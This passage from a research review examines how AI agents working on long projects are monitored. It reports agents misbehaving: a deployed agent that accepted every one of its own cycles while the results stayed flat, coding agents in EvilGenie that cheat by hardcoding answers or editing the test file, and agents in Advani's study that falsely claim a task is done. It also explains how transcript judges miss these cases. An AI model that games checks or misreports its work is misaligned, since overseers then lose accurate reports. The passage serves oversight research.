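It also requires the agent to try a structural change if its last three attempts only adjusted parameters. The new approach then gets up to five further attempts to beat the best score before the system returns to the earlier version. A similar rule might have helped the agent in the delta run, which spent hours on generated test cases and left whole features untouched.

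AutoSOTA improved on the published results of 105 papers, taking about five hours per paper on average. All eight agents contributed to that result, so it doesn't show how often the monitor was right. Each project also had a main score to beat, which made it much easier to tell whether a change had helped.

### The limit on judging one session

A better model can make fuller use of a transcript but can't recover information the transcript doesn't contain.

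Suppose a monitor reads one transcript at a time, and half of the transcripts come from stalled projects and half from progressing ones. Let s be the share of stalled-project transcripts that trigger an alarm, and p the share of progressing-project transcripts that do. The monitor is right when it raises an alarm in the first group or stays silent in the second, so

accuracy = ½s + ½(1 − p) = ½ + ½(s − p)

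Accuracy therefore depends only on the gap between s and p. The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest gap that any rule could achieve by sorting all possible transcripts into those that trigger an alarm and those that don't. This gives

best possible accuracy = ½ + TV/2

For example, the two kinds of project might produce transcripts in these invented proportions.

| What the transcript contains | Progressing project | Stalled project |
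|---|---|---|
| Several repairs and a successful test run | 80% | 70% |
| One repair after a long search | 15% | 20% |
| No repair | 5% | 10% |

The best rule raises an alarm for the last two rows. It catches 30% of the stalled projects and wrongly flags 20% of the progressing ones, so TV is 0.10 and accuracy is 55%. If the two columns were identical, TV would be 0 and every judge would be right half the time.

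The limit applies to a monitor that sees only the categories in the table. A judge that reads the details of each repair might find a difference that the categories don't capture, which would raise TV. Once the monitor has the whole transcript, only information from outside the transcript can raise TV further.

A monitor can also use evidence from a project's other sessions. If a judge reading one session is right 55% of the time, both for stagnating projects and for progressing ones, a majority vote over 11 independent sessions is right about 63% of the time, and over 101 sessions about 84%. Voting doesn't help if the judge is only guessing. The gain would be smaller with real sessions because those in one project resemble each other.

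Comparing sessions can reveal stagnation that doesn't show in any single transcript. Suppose every session in two projects fixes ten tests. In one project each session fixes a different ten, while in the other the same ten break between sessions and need fixing again. If every set of ten tests is equally likely to appear in a transcript from either project, you can't tell which project a single transcript came from. You can tell with two transcripts from the same project, because the lists of fixed tests match only in the stagnant one. The total variation distance between the two projects' transcript distributions is therefore 0 for single transcripts and 1 for pairs.

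*trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a judge that reads only the user's goal and the agent's final reply, and so can't detect a fault that leaves the reply unchanged. Xu (2026) tests a related result in *The Oversight Gap* and finds that models judge such cases well only when they have both a real second run to compare and an explicit rule for comparing it.

The limit doesn't apply if the transcript contains results from earlier sessions. For example, if the agent opens a table of past scores at the start, the judge can read it too. None of the studies described here measured how much the transcripts of stalled and progressing projects differ, so we can't use the formula to predict a real monitor's accuracy. But it does show why a supervisor should consider giving the judge more information before paying for a more capable judge.

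The formula also assumes equal numbers of stalled and progressing projects. If only a tenth of projects are stalled, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 90% of the time, so supervisors should ask for a monitor's detection and false-alarm rates separately.

### Three evaluators for the same agent

Outcome evaluators add information by measuring the result directly. Park and Choi compared an outcome evaluator with two evaluators that had to rely on the agent's text and files. In each run, an agent edited a website's sign-up pages over six cycles, aiming to get more people to sign up. After each cycle, an evaluator accepted or rejected the change. The system put accepted changes online, undid rejected ones and passed the evaluator's response to the agent.

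A program simulated the visitors and calculated the number of sign-ups from four properties of the site: whether it had a clear button to press, the size of the page, the number of steps, and the length of the text. Within a run, the program used the same random numbers in every cycle, so sign-ups could change only if the site changed. The agent and the simulator ran on separate networks, and the researchers checked before each run that the agent couldn't reach the simulator.

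The agent, its tools and its task were the same throughout, and only the evaluator differed:

- The self-report evaluator accepted a change if the agent had edited the files and explained why this was an improvement.
- The transcript judge was a stronger model than the agent. It read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence, reject by default and be wary of decorative additions that make a page heavier.
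- The outcome evaluator accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose.

Each evaluator had three runs, for a total of 54 cycles. The agent called its change an improvement in every cycle, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of cycles.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted per run, of 6 | Accepted changes that did harm | Real improvements rejected | Highest sign-ups reached | Sign-ups at the end |
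|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 6.0 | 56% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Transcript judge | 3.0 | 44% | 38% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outcome evaluator | 2.7 | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The sign-up figures are averages over the three runs, and the starting average was 33.3. All three setups made large gains in the first cycle because the original site had obvious problems, but their results differed afterward.

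In one self-report run, the agent removed unnecessary steps and rewrote a weak landing page, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in three cycles. It then added a line about the site's popularity, an email field and a customer quotation. All three are commonly recommended for such pages, but each one lowered sign-ups, which ended at 91. The agent recorded six improvements in a row. A best-so-far score would have stayed at 104, showing that an earlier version was better.

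The transcript judge was more careful, but it made mistakes in both directions. It approved a new banner with a list of benefits as a clean change, and sign-ups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites after flagging their links as broken, although they raised sign-ups by 15 and 16. Overall, it accepted 4 of the 10 changes that didn't help and 5 of the 8 that did. If the two kinds were equally common, it would be right about 61% of the time.

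Park and Choi argue that the judge lacked information rather than skill. It could work out page size or word count from the files, but they contained nothing that showed how visitors would respond.

To test this explanation, the researchers gave the agent a different task, whose success anyone could verify from the files. The task required a website with a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The transcript judge accepted no unproductive changes, while the self-report evaluator still accepted every change, half of which brought no gain. An independent judge can therefore work well when the files contain the evidence, but the agent's own approval is a poor check even then.

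The agent might also have done better under the outcome evaluator because it received the exact sign-up numbers after each cycle. To test this, the researchers repeated those three runs but told the agent only whether the evaluator had accepted the change. Final sign-ups averaged 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent saw the numbers. This suggests that the decision to keep or undo a change mattered more than the numbers, though three runs can't rule out a moderate effect from seeing them.

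### Six weeks of accepted cycles

The experiment was prompted by the deployed agent that ran a consumer web service and judged its own work for six weeks. The agent counted new analysis as progress and accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups, payments and search-engine listings were flat or zero.

The agent noticed that nothing was improving, but under its own rule, that observation counted as another new analysis and therefore as a reason to continue. A monitor that searched the transcript for an admission of stagnation might have found one.

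Park and Choi then switched to an evaluator that ran as a separate process and checked real-world results. If the results had not moved and there was no valid evidence of work that might move them, such as a new live page, the evaluator wrote a rejection file that the agent had to read at the start of the next cycle. The agent promptly went from analysis to releasing changes. This shift in behavior doesn't by itself show that more people signed up.

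The arrangement suits projects that span many sessions because it doesn't depend on any one conversation. The evaluator can compare today's figures with last month's, and the rejection file remains when the agent starts a new session. However, one deployment without a comparison can't show that the new evaluator caused the change.

### Objections to the experiment

Some of the outcome evaluator's success follows from its definition. It accepts a change only if sign-ups rise, and Park and Choi count a mistake only when an evaluator accepts a change that doesn't raise sign-ups, so it can't make mistakes. Its score can't fall either. Park and Choi acknowledge this and base their argument on how often the other evaluators made mistakes, which they had to measure.

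Park and Choi also changed their main measure. The registration draft counted an accepted change as a mistake only if sign-ups stayed exactly the same, while the final version also counts changes that reduced sign-ups. Under the original definition, all three evaluators would have had an error rate of zero on the sign-up task, because every unhelpful change that the two text-based evaluators accepted reduced sign-ups. Park and Choi argue that ignoring the worse error would make no sense, and they report both versions. The new definition is clearly better, but they never formally froze the registration before running the experiment, so they describe the results as exploratory.

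The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much. The judge's 44% is 4 of 9 accepted changes. Even if those changes were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 79%, and changes in the same run are not independent. Each evaluator also saw a different series of changes, because the agent started over in every run. The contrast between the sign-up task and the task with visible requirements is more persuasive than either figure alone, but it also comes from three runs with one judge.

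A more basic objection is that the simulator's designers defined success themselves. They chose four properties and their weights, then asked a judge that didn't know the weights to predict the result. With other weights, a customer quotation might have raised sign-ups and the judge's prediction might have been correct. Park and Choi reply that real websites behave similarly, citing research on controlled web experiments in which about two-thirds of the ideas experts found plausible failed to help. They claim only that the gap exists, and they expect its size to depend on the simulator.

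That answer is reasonable, but the simulator makes outcome evaluation unusually easy because it responds at once and without noise. Real sign-ups arrive over days and vary by chance, so an evaluator that accepts a change whenever sign-ups rise and rejects it whenever they fall would often be wrong. It would need to wait for more data or require a difference larger than normal variation, and either would slow the project.

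An exact measurement can still reward the wrong thing. In one case, the agent removed the email confirmation step for new users, and simulated sign-ups rose by 7. The transcript judge rejected the change because it would add unverified sign-ups. In the experiment, this counts as one of the judge's three wrongly rejected improvements, although many site owners would agree with the judge. If the judge was right, its error rate falls from 3 of 8 to 2 of 7.

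The outcome evaluator accepts such changes because it measures only sign-ups. Park and Choi acknowledge the problem and suggest using several outcomes or adjusting them for quality. For a sign-up page, the evaluator could count only users who confirm their address and return a week later. A transcript judge could also review accepted changes for side effects that the metric doesn't cover.

An evaluator that requires an immediate gain can also block useful exploration. It would reject a reorganization that leaves the score unchanged but makes later features easier to add. It would also reject a new method that starts out worse than the old one, even though such a method succeeded in Tan and colleagues' processor task.

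Park and Choi suggest tightening the rule only after the outcomes have been flat for some time. Another solution is AutoSOTA's five extra attempts, which let the agent build on a worse version for a while without losing the best one. A supervisor can do the same by letting the agent explore on a separate copy and replacing the main version only when the result improves.

### When a judge that reads text is enough

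Outcome evaluation is often expensive, so it helps to know when a transcript judge is enough. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a setup where they could easily cheat by writing the expected answers into their programs or editing the file that ran the tests. A judge then read the problem and the final code and decided whether the solution was honest.

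Several judges checked 308 solutions by Codex and Claude Code for cheating. On problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 missed no known cases and raised one false alarm, while two older models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, made no errors. On the nine problems with ambiguous requirements or faulty tests, GPT-5 missed two cases and raised two false alarms, but most of these were debatable.

Hidden tests added little. Some of Claude Code's solutions used shortcuts that don't solve the problem in general, and three of these passed every test, including the hidden ones. Reading the code can be a more reliable way to catch this kind of fault than measuring its results, at least when there are few hidden tests (here, at most ten per problem).

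These results fit the same explanation as Park and Choi's, though the two seem to contradict each other. When a program contains a list of expected answers, the judge can see the evidence of cheating in the code. The study had only 12 confirmed cases of cheating, and people mainly checked solutions that an automatic method had flagged. Gabor and colleagues expect cheating to be harder to detect in large codebases with complex goals, which most long projects have. A search for cheating also won't reveal stagnation in an honest agent.

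Judges can fail even when the transcript contains useful evidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false success, in which an agent claims to have finished a task but the records show otherwise. For example, an airline agent might announce a refund that never appears in the database.

The main data are 9,876 customer-service conversations from a public benchmark. Advani tested five judges with five kinds of instructions, such as a checklist or a request to go through the conversation step by step. In a further test, three of the judges also received the full task specification. Advani measured how well each judge separated false successes from real ones, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No combination scored above 0.65.

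The judges tended to believe confident language, rating a task as more complete when the agent wrote that it had successfully completed something, whether or not it had. Removing the final message helped some judges a little, but the best score was still only 0.64.

A much simpler detector, which learned from the frequencies of words and word pairs, scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. If a supervisor could review only the 10% of conversations that looked most suspicious, this detector would find 72% of the false successes, while the best judge would find 13%. Half of the detector's alarms would be false. The text therefore contained a signal that the judges failed to use, so the limit on single-session monitoring can't explain their poor results.

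Failures were labeled as false successes based on phrases in the final messages, so a detector trained on those messages might simply learn the phrases. Advani therefore trained a version on the rest of the conversation, and it did nearly as well. A second benchmark, of tasks in personal apps, avoided the problem by labeling failures from a status that the agent had entered in a database. There, a detector that saw only the sequence of the agent's calls scored 0.95 at telling false successes from failures the agent had admitted, while the best judge scored 0.54.

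Such a detector needs training examples with known outcomes, and it performs worse in settings it wasn't trained on. One trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored no more than about 0.7. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new setting raised the score to around 0.8. For a long project, this suggests measuring the outcomes of some sessions carefully and using them to train a lightweight detector for the rest. That detector would find false claims about single tasks, but to find stagnation it would need examples of stalled projects and information from more than one session.

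Advani found that false success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check independently whether the problem was solved. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can see the result, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis to test, because only telecom had such a check and it differed from the other settings in other ways too.
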